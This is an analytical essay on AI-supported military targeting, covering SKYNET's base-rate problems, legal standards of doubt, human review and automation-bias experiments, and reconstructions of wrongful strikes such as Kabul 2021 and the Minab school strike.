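The best-documented search with a very low base rate comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides dated June 2012 that The Intercept published, describes a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan.

The analysts started with seven phones known to belong to couriers. They described each phone by 80 features of its owner's travel and calls. Then they left out one courier's phone at a time, trained the software on the other six, and tested whether it could find the missing one. They treated a random sample of 100,000 other phones as belonging to non-targets.

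A simple method, which compared every phone with the average courier's, had a false alarm rate of 20 per cent at best. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reduced the rate to 0.18 per cent if the analysts accepted missing half of the couriers. The analysts then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", kept the phones with "interesting" travel patterns and added them to the training examples, which reduced the rate to 0.008 per cent.

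A false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent would produce 99,000 false alarms among 55 million phones, and a rate of 0.008 per cent would produce 4,400. Both totals follow from the slides, but the larger one describes the software before the extra training data. The smaller one rests on very little evidence, since 0.008 per cent of 100,000 phones is eight phones. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could be anywhere between about 2,000 and 9,000.

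The slides do not give the number of couriers in Pakistan. If there were 500, the better version would have flagged 250 couriers' phones and 4,400 other phones, so about 5 per cent of its flags would have been right. Pakistan would have needed 8,800 couriers for half of the flags to be right.

The test of whether the software could find couriers was weaker still, because it included only seven. The analysts also reported a ranking score, the average of one divided by each hidden courier's place on the list. This score fell from about 1/10 to 1/14 after they added the new training data, so the new data did not improve every measure. A score of 1/14 could result from one courier in second place and six far down the list.

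The software still did better than chance. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, while a random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one on average. But monitoring a phone does not prove that its owner is a courier, and the status of the other 479 was unknown.

The phone with the highest score among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who covers militants has to travel to meet them, as a courier does, so the features that produced the score were poor evidence of whether he was a reporter or a courier.

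SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* reports that Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, considered the random forest a good method but found the training data insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. Jim Treinen, a security researcher quoted in the same article, expected that human analysts made the final decisions. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* stresses that outsiders do not know how the agency used the results. The slides therefore cannot support a claim about how many people SKYNET killed.

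They also concern couriers, who are not a category in the law of targeting. A courier who carries orders for an ambush the next day is probably taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who carries letters or money between members of an armed group may not be, even if the software correctly labelled him a courier.

### What the law says about doubt

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt, but the article does not specify how much doubt is enough. If the slightest doubt counted, armies could hardly ever attack people who fight without uniforms. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

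The article covers doubt about whether someone is a civilian, but not doubt about whether a known civilian is taking part in hostilities, for example by acting as a lookout. The Red Cross's guidance extends the presumption to this second kind of doubt, so a woman who might be a lookout keeps her protection unless the attacker can resolve the doubt.

The guidance requires less strict proof than a criminal trial. An attacker must be as certain as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, given the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake in either direction would cause. A soldier under fire may therefore act on less evidence than a team that has watched a house for three days.

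Until 2023, the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual rejected a presumption of civilian status under customary law. It warned that such a rule might demand more certainty than is possible in war and might encourage defenders to mix fighters with civilians. Under the July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are lawful targets.

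The revised wording still differs from Article 50(1) of the Protocol, under which doubt is the reason to withhold an attack. The Manual allows an attack on the basis of information, but does not specify how strongly that information must point to a lawful target. Wolf still cited the July 2023 edition in November 2025. The department can amend the Manual without a vote in Congress, so an investigator should use the edition in force on the day of the strike.

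International courts have mostly dealt with uncertainty when deciding whether to convict someone. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that, in cases of doubt, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. This test favours the accused because criminal courts give defendants the benefit of the doubt. An officer deciding whether to fire must give that benefit to the potential target, so a strike may break that rule even if it would not lead to a conviction.

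In its 2006 ruling on targeted killings, the Israeli Supreme Court required that information about a person's identity and activity be "most thoroughly verified", as quoted by Just Security, and placed a heavy burden of proof on the army. The court said more about how an army must investigate than about how sure it must be afterwards, so even a very high score would not meet the requirement if nobody had checked it.

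The strictest wording on how sure an attacker must be comes from policy. President Obama's 2013 rules for strikes outside areas of active hostilities required near certainty that a lawful target was present and that no non-combatants would be killed or injured. His administration did not present this as a requirement of the law of war, and later presidents replaced the rules. Even when officials are nearly certain who is present, whether that person is a lawful target depends on how the government interprets the law.

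In *Know Your Enemy*, Marchant (2019) compared US, British and German practice and argued that better surveillance technology had raised the standard of intelligence expected of attackers. But she found that this had not yet become a clear standard that every state could follow, and that secrecy about targeting made practice hard to study.

Human Rights Watch makes a more basic objection to systems such as Lavender, arguing that scoring a whole population for suspicion creates presumptions that people are military targets, when the law presumes that they are civilians. The objection is strong if a score alone can put someone on a target list. But scoring need not reverse the legal presumption, since a calculation with a base rate of 1 per cent starts by treating every person as 99 per cent likely to be protected. The problem arises when users read the score without considering the base rate.

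### Whether to put a number on certainty

None of these standards contains a percentage. Vestner's proposal, described earlier, would let armed forces set a threshold, such as 80 per cent, as long as it was at least 50 per cent.

With a number, investigators could check whether the estimate for a particular strike met the required level, and testers could check whether people with that estimate usually turned out to be lawful targets. Two units using the same system could not apply different standards unnoticed. Staff would also have to state their base rate and explain why they treated pieces of evidence as independent, the steps where a calculation is most likely to go wrong.

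Lawyers are reluctant, with good reason, to set a fixed percentage for how sure an attacker must be. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued in 2019 that how much uncertainty an attacker may accept depends on the circumstances, including the value of the target and the likely consequences of a mistake. Requiring 80 per cent certainty in every case would be too strict for a soldier facing what looks like a suicide bomber and too lenient for a planned strike on a sleeping man.

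A statistical estimate can also be accurate for a group but badly wrong about one member of it. According to Just Security, Allied mathematicians in the Second World War used serial numbers to estimate German tank production at 246 a month. The true figure was 245, while conventional intelligence had suggested 1,400. That estimate was of a total, so errors about individual tanks did not matter. In the Gaza building estimates, a correct average for the neighbourhood could still be badly wrong for one house, because families crowd together during a war. Estimates of a person's status have the same weakness.

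Commanders have another reason to resist a numerical threshold. If a rule allows attacks at 90 per cent, the estimates are accurate and everyone attacked scores exactly 90, then 100 of every 1,000 people attacked will not be lawful targets. An order that stated the threshold could look as if it accepted a quota of civilian deaths, and prosecutors and journalists could quote it. Leaving the threshold out would make the deaths harder to foresee but just as likely.

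Analysts may also stop checking once they reach the required percentage. Article 57 would not allow that, since an attacker who could easily make another check must do so even if the estimate is already 90 per cent. A numerical threshold can therefore only be a minimum. It is better suited to deciding whether a system is accurate enough to use than to deciding whether to attack a particular person.

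### Killing a civilian or sparing a fighter

Any threshold implies a judgement about how bad it is to wrongly kill a civilian compared with wrongly sparing a fighter. Suppose the first mistake is *k* times as bad as the second, and that nothing else matters. An attack is then justified only if the probability that the person is a lawful target exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If killing the civilian is four times as bad, the threshold is 80 per cent, the figure in Vestner's example. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 per cent.

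Philosophers disagree about the ratio. Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued in 2005 that a state's duty to protect its own soldiers outranks its duty to spare civilians who are neither its citizens nor under its effective control. If that ranking is applied to doubt about a person's status, an attacker can be less sure whenever sparing a fighter would endanger troops. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care with the other side's civilians as they would with their own. Few armies would bomb a house in their own capital on a 65 per cent chance that the man inside was a fighter, so on this view they should not do so elsewhere.

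Adil Haque, a legal philosopher, defends a demanding standard of certainty by distinguishing killing from letting die. A soldier who shoots a civilian kills him, while one who spares a fighter at most fails to prevent deaths the fighter may cause later. If killing is the graver wrong, evidence that someone is only slightly more likely to be a fighter than a civilian is not enough to justify shooting. Seth Lazar adds that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely the person seemed to be innocent at the time, so the attacker's uncertainty affects how wrong the killing was as well as whether the attacker has an excuse.

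Militaries reply that sparing a fighter can also lead to deaths, including those of civilians. That argument is strongest when an attack is imminent and there is no other way to stop it. It is much weaker for a man at home whom a system has flagged because of his contacts, since the harm he might do is uncertain and the army can usually keep watching him.

### The calculated probabilities against the standards

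The table compares three kinds of flag with each standard, assuming that the flag is the only evidence and that nobody has yet reviewed it. The entries are judgements because the standards contain no numbers.

| Standard | 15% of flags right | 65% of flags right | 90% of flags right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption in case of doubt, as the Red Cross reads it | Person remains protected | Person remains protected, except perhaps in an emergency | Depends on urgency and on what else the attacker could check |
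| US Manual since July 2023 | Not met | Open to dispute | Probably met |
| Reasonable belief, as in the Galić case | Not met | Hard to defend if there was time to check | Possibly met |
| Israeli judgment of 2006 | Not met | Not met | Not met without thorough verification |
| Near certainty | Not met | Not met | Not met |

A flag from the original example, with its 5 per cent false positive rate, does not meet any of the legal standards, because the person is more than five times as likely to be protected as to be a lawful target. If a flag is 65 per cent likely to be right, whether that is enough depends on how the law is read. At 90 per cent, it also depends on how much time the attacker had, since an attacker who could have made another check but did not will struggle to argue that the remaining doubt was unavoidable.

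Reaching higher levels by software alone would take very low error rates. If a system found 900 of the 1,000 targets in the population of 100,000, it could wrongly flag only 47 of the other 99,000 people for 95 per cent of its flags to be right. For 99 per cent, the limit is nine, a false positive rate of about 0.009 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low, testers would have to try the system on at least about 33,000 people reliably known not to be targets, and it would have to flag none of them.

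## What a human reviewer can catch

Software alone is unlikely to reach such low error rates, so armed forces rely on people to reject wrong flags before an attack. How much this helps depends on what the reviewers look at and how many wrong flags they catch.

### Two ways to check a target

In a plausibility review, an analyst checks whether a proposed target looks right by reading the score and list of contacts in the file the software has compiled and watching the video clip. The analyst may notice that the clip shows the wrong street or that the picture plainly contradicts the label.

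Many wrong flags will pass such a review because the software selects people whose records resemble those of fighters, and anyone who reads the same records will see the same resemblance. In the example of 100,000 adults, this is how the better system came to flag 495 of the 99,000 people who were not targets. Similarly, if the tracker has swapped the shepherd and the bomb-layer, the file is still consistent, so the analyst has no reason to doubt it.

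An independent check uses evidence the software has not used. Engineers can inspect the hole, or an informant can say who lives in the house. These sources may also be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong about the same people for the same reason as the software. Replaying the original video from the moment the two men met under the tree is a partly independent check, because it could reveal the swap but not what the camera failed to record.

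### How many wrong flags a reviewer must catch

Suppose a reviewer rejects half of the better system's 495 wrong flags and a tenth of its 900 right ones. That leaves about 248 wrong flags and 810 right ones, which raises the share that are right from 65 to 77 per cent. In the table, the share of wrong flags the reviewer rejects varies, while the number of right flags remaining stays at 810.

| Share of wrong flags caught | Wrong flags left | Share of remaining flags that are right |
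|---|---|---|
| 0% | 495 | 62% |
| 10% | about 446 | 65% |
| 50% | about 248 | 77% |
| 80% | 99 | 89% |
| 90% | about 50 | 94% |
| 99% | about 5 | 99% |

A reviewer who rejects a tenth of the right flags and a tenth of the wrong ones makes the list shorter but no more accurate. To show that review works, an army has to show that the flags its reviewers rejected were wrong, not just report how many they rejected. For 95 per cent of the remaining flags to be right, the reviewer would have to catch about 91 per cent of the wrong ones.

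Review also cannot make up for a poor system. The system with a 5 per cent false positive rate produced 4,950 wrong flags. If the reviewer catches half of them, 2,475 remain alongside the 810 correct ones, so only about a quarter of the remaining flags are correct.

### Experiments on machine advice

Psychologists study both automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking, and algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

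In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested people in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each. Each picture had a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had shown. A robot that had told them it could be wrong then gave a random opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

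When the robot disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment changed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and the 423 US adults in the second changed theirs 67 per cent of the time. The students' accuracy fell from 72 per cent for their first answers to 54 per cent for their final answers after the robot disagreed, and the US adults' accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. People changed their answers more often when they were unsure, and they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

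The symbol had disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so participants could check its advice only against their memory. They were not selected for military experience, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real targeting procedures. The results show how strongly advice can sway people who have little evidence of their own, but not how often targeting staff would defer to such advice.

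Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice that was right or wrong at random, and were told it came from either an AI or a human analyst. They changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not show how often the advice misled people.

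Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. The advice was wrong in about half of these rounds, so the estimated rates when it was wrong were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

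Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates distrust, because the study counted every unchanged answer as a rejection. Judging by the number of rounds it analysed, the study seems to have included those in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-placed trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to how often the adviser was right. A misleading test report could therefore mislead even careful reviewers.

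The cadets were future officers, not experienced targeting staff. They were also better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of their practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The study adjusted for this difference but cannot show whether military training made the cadets more resistant to bad advice.

The largest of these studies with military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close copy of a real targeting system, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, and found algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who carried out the study with two colleagues, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more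 readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision support system. The difference disappeared when participants received more detail, and the researchers found no automation bias.

This is the best evidence against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. But Shereshevsky's account covers how readily participants approved strikes, not whether they caught wrong targets. Someone who distrusts a machine may reject as many correct proposals as wrong ones. If more detail made participants approve more of the machine's proposals, their decisions improved only if those proposals were sound. The University of Haifa describes the project as a survey with simulated decisions, so participants did not face the pressures or consequences of a real strike.

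People's reports of their own trust are weaker evidence, because advice can influence people who do not notice its effect. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, no participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly.

### Conditions that decide whether review works

Time is the most obvious condition. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each of the 1,395 flags in the example can finish the list in one eight-hour day. At two hours per flag, a team of 20 would need more than 17 working days. Wolf notes that the same number of operators can process fewer targets if they spend more time on each one. An army can add reviewers or accept a shorter target list.

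The number of targets to review can grow faster than any review staff. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process identifies 100 targets a year, while an AI system proposes 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Reviewers would have roughly 180 times as many files to check.

Reviewers also need access to the underlying data. The cadets could compare the aircraft's visible features with a guide, while Holbrook's participants could not look at the symbol again. This may help explain why the cadets followed bad advice much less often, although the two experiments differed in many other ways. In targeting, reviewers must be able to open the original video and see the evidence against the label. A reviewer who sees only the file on the man at the house cannot know that the tracker once followed two men. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI-supported procedures can narrow the options before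 a commander knows there is a choice.

Expectations affect what reviewers notice. At Kunduz, German officers who felt under siege saw insurgents in a crowd that the American pilots had doubts about. A system's good record can also make reviewers less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If better software cut the 495 wrong flags to 100, a reviewer who still caught half would miss 50, but one who now trusted the system and caught a tenth would miss 90.

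Finally, reviewers must be free to reject targets. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine, command climate and how an institution evaluates its staff determine whether staff treat judgement as a duty or a source of delay. Kahn and colleagues add that an army can cause errors even when the individual operator is unbiased, if its procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants. An investigator can ask whether a rejection requires more paperwork than an approval, and what happened to people who rejected many targets.

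### What the militaries say about their reviews

The most disputed review time is for Israel's Lavender system. An interview in Responsible Statecraft cites a press report that operators spent only 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check whether the person was male or female. A check that short could be at most a plausibility review. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong, citing later Washington Post reporting. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Even if they are right, civilians could still have been at risk, because a low confidence threshold leads the system to flag more people wrongly, however long reviewers take.

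Israel's official procedure is much more demanding. According to the legal journal JUSTICE (2026), a trained and authorised intelligence analyst must identify the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. Legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers then revise the proposed targets in a "Target Room", and only a military commander can decide to use force.

The Gospel system proposes locations used by militants. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* reports that the Israeli military aims for a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike, while media sources say the analyst merely confirms the target. A match is good evidence only if the analyst made their recommendation without seeing Gospel's, because an analyst who had seen it may simply have agreed with it.

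The official descriptions set out how review should work, while the press accounts are based on people's descriptions of how it worked in practice. Both could be accurate if staff took shortcuts or procedures differed between units. Records of how long each review took, what the reviewer opened and which proposals were rejected would help show whether practice matched the official procedure, but neither the official descriptions nor the press accounts provide them.

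US officials also stress that people make the final decision. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote that they always will, and that AI could cut processes that take hours or even days to seconds (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). His statement establishes who has the authority to approve a strike, but not how long that person has to decide or what they must check.

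### Design choices and the evidence for them

One proposal is that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. This would show how often the two disagree, but reviewers may still abandon their judgement. Holbrook's participants answered first and still gave way in most disagreements, whereas the cadets, who also answered first, seldom switched to wrong advice. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order matters. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced overtrust. They suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. None of these studies shows that such measures work for targeting.

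A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose the second also rejects half of the wrong flags and a tenth of the right ones, independently of the first. That leaves 729 right flags and about 124 wrong ones, which raises the share of right flags from 77 to 85 per cent, but the share would stay at 77 per cent if the second reviewer always agreed with the first.

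Keeping the second reviewer away from the first one's notes may not be enough to make the reviews independent. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI continued to make its errors when they no longer had its help. Two analysts who learned to recognise fighters from the same software could therefore share its mistakes even if they never speak to each other. It would be safer to choose a second reviewer who has not worked with the system and give them a different source.

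Showing reviewers how uncertain the system is could help them see which files need the most attention. The experiments support this only indirectly because they varied a general description of the adviser's testing, not the stated confidence in each answer. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the share of changed answers by less than two percentage points. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A display would be more useful if it identified the weak step, for example by noting that the tracker lost the man for 12 seconds under a tree.

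Commanders can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting test cases. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes drills in which an AI system deliberately makes errors that operators should catch by comparing its conclusions with other data. Leaders can then judge whether the risk of over-reliance outweighs the time saved. The paper's military example is hypothetical, so it does not show that drills improve targeting. Drills would, however, measure the detection rate assumed in the table above.

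A drill needs enough cases to be informative. If reviewers catch 20 of 40 planted errors, their true detection rate could be from about 35 to 65 per cent. The errors must also resemble real ones, such as a swapped track or a borrowed phone, because reviewers who catch obvious mistakes may still miss difficult ones. Testers should include correct files as well, to measure how many lawful targets the reviewers reject. They must also ensure that nobody can act on a planted file.

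### Comparing AI-supported review with people alone

People also misidentify targets without AI, as defenders of these systems point out. According to *Out of three or four in a room*, a military investigation blamed the Kabul strike of August 2021 on people misreading the intelligence. In the aircraft experiment, even the cadets got 23 per cent of their practice answers wrong, with no time limit and nothing hidden. People can also cause deaths by rejecting a system's correct advice. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected the result and shot the aircraft down.

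These cases show that human judgement is fallible, but they do not show that adding AI improves it. The Pentagon's accuracy figures for Maven compared the software and the analysts working separately. A fair test would compare analysts working alone with analysts using the software, on the same cases and with the same time. Testers would need reliable evidence of who was a lawful target, from sources that neither group had used. They would count the civilians wrongly approved as targets and the fighters missed. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that a pilot study of AI-supported battlefield decisions led to a call for more rigorous experiments, with tighter control of other factors that might explain the results.

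The test would also have to account for the number of targets. Suppose analysts alone approve 100 targets a year and are wrong about 20 per cent of them, while analysts with AI approve 50 a day and are wrong about 5 per cent. The error rate falls by three-quarters, but the number of people wrongly approved for attack rises from 20 a year to more than 900.

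## How wrongful strikes came about, and what AI had to do with them

Those totals are invented, because armed forces do not publish how many people they wrongly approve for attack. Outsiders can study only the individual strikes that investigators or journalists have reconstructed. Most of these killed many people or left witnesses who could describe them, so they show how errors arise but not how often errors occur.

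| Strike | What the attackers believed | Who or what was there | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan, Afghanistan, February 2010 | Insurgents were moving to attack US troops | Civilians travelling in three vehicles | None |
| Kabul, August 2021 | A man was driving a car bomb | An aid worker on his way home | None in the findings |
| Gaza, April 2024 | Hamas gunmen were in three cars | Seven aid workers | None in the findings |
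| Barisha, Syria, October 2019 | A vehicle near a raid was hostile | Three farm labourers | Software reportedly detected the vehicle |
| Al-Qaim, Iraq, February 2024 | The target belonged to an Iran-backed armed group | A student beside the car that the missile destroyed | Unknown |
| Minab, Iran, February 2026 | A building was part of a naval base | A primary school | Staff used AI-supported software; its share of the blame is disputed |

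### People misread from the air

On 21 February 2010, US special forces were searching for insurgents near a village in Uruzgan province. Before dawn, three vehicles appeared some distance away, and a Predator drone followed them for more than three hours. Intercepted messages suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering. The drone's crew, who were in Nevada, thought they could see weapons. When the travellers stopped to pray, the crew took that as a further sign that they were Taliban.

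Video analysts in Florida, watching the same footage, reported possible children. The crew disputed this, and in messages to the ground commander "children" became "adolescents". By then the vehicles were driving away from the troops. Helicopters attacked the vehicles anyway, killing up to 23 civilians and wounding 12, according to the US military investigation. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, blamed the crew's inaccurate reporting and the command posts that failed to question it.

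The Uruzgan strike took place seven years before Project Maven began, so it shows how badly people can go wrong without AI. A better detector might not have helped, because trained viewers had already spotted the children, but their doubt did not reach the person who decided to strike. Those conducting the strike also inferred from the vehicles' movements that an attack was coming, and still believed this after the vehicles changed direction.

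The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US forces had a tip about another attack, involving a white Toyota Corolla at a particular location. They followed a white Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and thought the water containers he loaded were explosives. The missile killed ten people, seven of them children. According to Articles of War, the dead were Ahmadi, three of his children and six other relatives and neighbours.

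If the tip had been about Ahmadi, the attack would have met the legal test under every reading, because a man driving a car bomb to its target is taking a direct part in hostilities. The mistake was factual. The US military at first called the attack a "righteous strike". After the New York Times showed otherwise, an Air Force investigation blamed "execution errors" combined with "confirmation bias", but found no violation of the law.

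The investigation also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, although viewers could easily have missed the child in real time. Eight hours of surveillance had therefore not provided an effective check for civilians just before the launch. The published findings do not attribute any role in the strike to AI.

In Gaza on 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone team was watching aid trucks bringing food to a warehouse for the charity World Central Kitchen. The team saw an armed man on one of the trucks. When the charity's cars left the warehouse, the team concluded that gunmen had got into them, partly because it mistook a bag for a weapon. It then struck three cars one after another, killing all seven aid workers in them.

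World Central Kitchen had given the Israeli military its route, but the plan had not reached the officers who ordered the attack. The charity's logo was on the roofs of the cars, but the drone's camera could not show it at night. The Israeli military investigated the attack, called it a grave mistake that broke its own procedures, and dismissed two officers. Mark Binskin, a former head of the Australian armed forces who reviewed the case for his government, thought armed local guards on the convoy had probably added to the confusion.

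Even a correct sighting of a rifle would not have shown that the person carrying it was taking part in hostilities, because a guard who carries one to protect food from looters is not doing so. The check that failed was simpler than judging conduct, since it required someone to compare the cars with a list of aid movements that the army already had.

The Israeli findings and Binskin's review both explain the strike by what people saw, assumed and failed to pass on. Neither supports a connection to Lavender, although one was easy to assume because +972 Magazine published its account of Lavender two days after the strike.

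### Two strikes with a reported link to AI

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that most US sensors were pointed at the compound. Maven's software then detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

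On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. But a vehicle is not a lawful target in itself, and the detection contained no information about the people inside. Without the detection, the three men might have driven past unnoticed. Instead, the commander had to decide quickly about a car that nobody had been watching, and no public source explains what he thought it was or what he did to check.

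The evidence for the link is thin. The account of the detection comes from Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, and the rest comes mostly from what Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

Even less is known about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died in the Iraqi city of al-Qaim in February 2024. According to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, a Russian-language account, he went outside after hearing a noise in the sky, and a missile destroyed the car he was standing beside. US forces carried out 85 strikes on Iran-backed groups in Iraq and Syria that night. A military official later said that Maven's algorithms had helped select targets.

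The military eventually accepted that a US strike had probably killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence. It said it could not tell whether AI had been used in the strike. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone had singled him out. He may have been a bystander at a correctly identified target, in which case the question is whether the attackers did enough to protect the people nearby. The evidence falls well short of showing that AI chose him, but it does not rule out that AI contributed to his death.

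### Minab: a school in an old target record

On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and its grounds during a school day. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) puts the death toll between 157 and 168. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media have reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

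The attackers' error was about the building, which they had on record as part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Nobody has suggested that they took the children for fighters. The legal question was therefore whether the building was a military objective, not whether anyone in it was directly participating in hostilities. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who is in doubt about a school must treat it as civilian.

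The school building was once inside the base. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites satellite images that show a wall appearing between the two between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the images showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image from 1 December 2025 that shows people in front of the walled-off school. The school also had its own website.

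*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019. The analyst's note was in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database staff use to develop targets, and nobody preparing the strike saw it. The article is the fullest account of the Pentagon's internal investigation and relies on unnamed officials who took part in it.

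That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry.

Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

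These warnings reportedly concerned the age of the intelligence and did not identify the site as a school. But commanders could see from them which records needed rechecking, and a recent satellite image would have shown the playground. US doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.

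Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that a serious violation becomes a war crime if someone commits it deliberately or recklessly. A commander who had no reason to suspect that a record was out of date is in a different legal position from one who saw a warning and went ahead.

### Whether humans or AI were to blame

Early suspicion fell on AI, and more than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Within three weeks of the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who instead blamed those who had gathered the intelligence and built the target lists.

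Albergotti argues that the base at Minab was a fixed site that US forces had probably listed long before the war, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. He adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel and a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

He is right that no image-recognition program is known to have mistaken a school for a naval base. People entered the classification and failed to correct it. But his article came out in March, and the investigators' accounts published in September complicate his account. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists took several minutes instead of the hours staff used to need.

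Some staff at Central Command also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the investigators did not know where that expectation came from. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Even if the software worked as its contract required, staff may have skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it for them. In the Minab case, staff apparently took the absence of a warning as reassurance, which differs from the automation bias in the experiments described earlier, where people deferred to a machine's advice.

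That is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that warnings did appear and commanders bypassed them. The two groups of sources may be describing different people or different programs. For example, intelligence staff might have seen a notice about a record's age that people working in Maven never received. The public accounts do not establish who saw what, but the full investigation should be able to.

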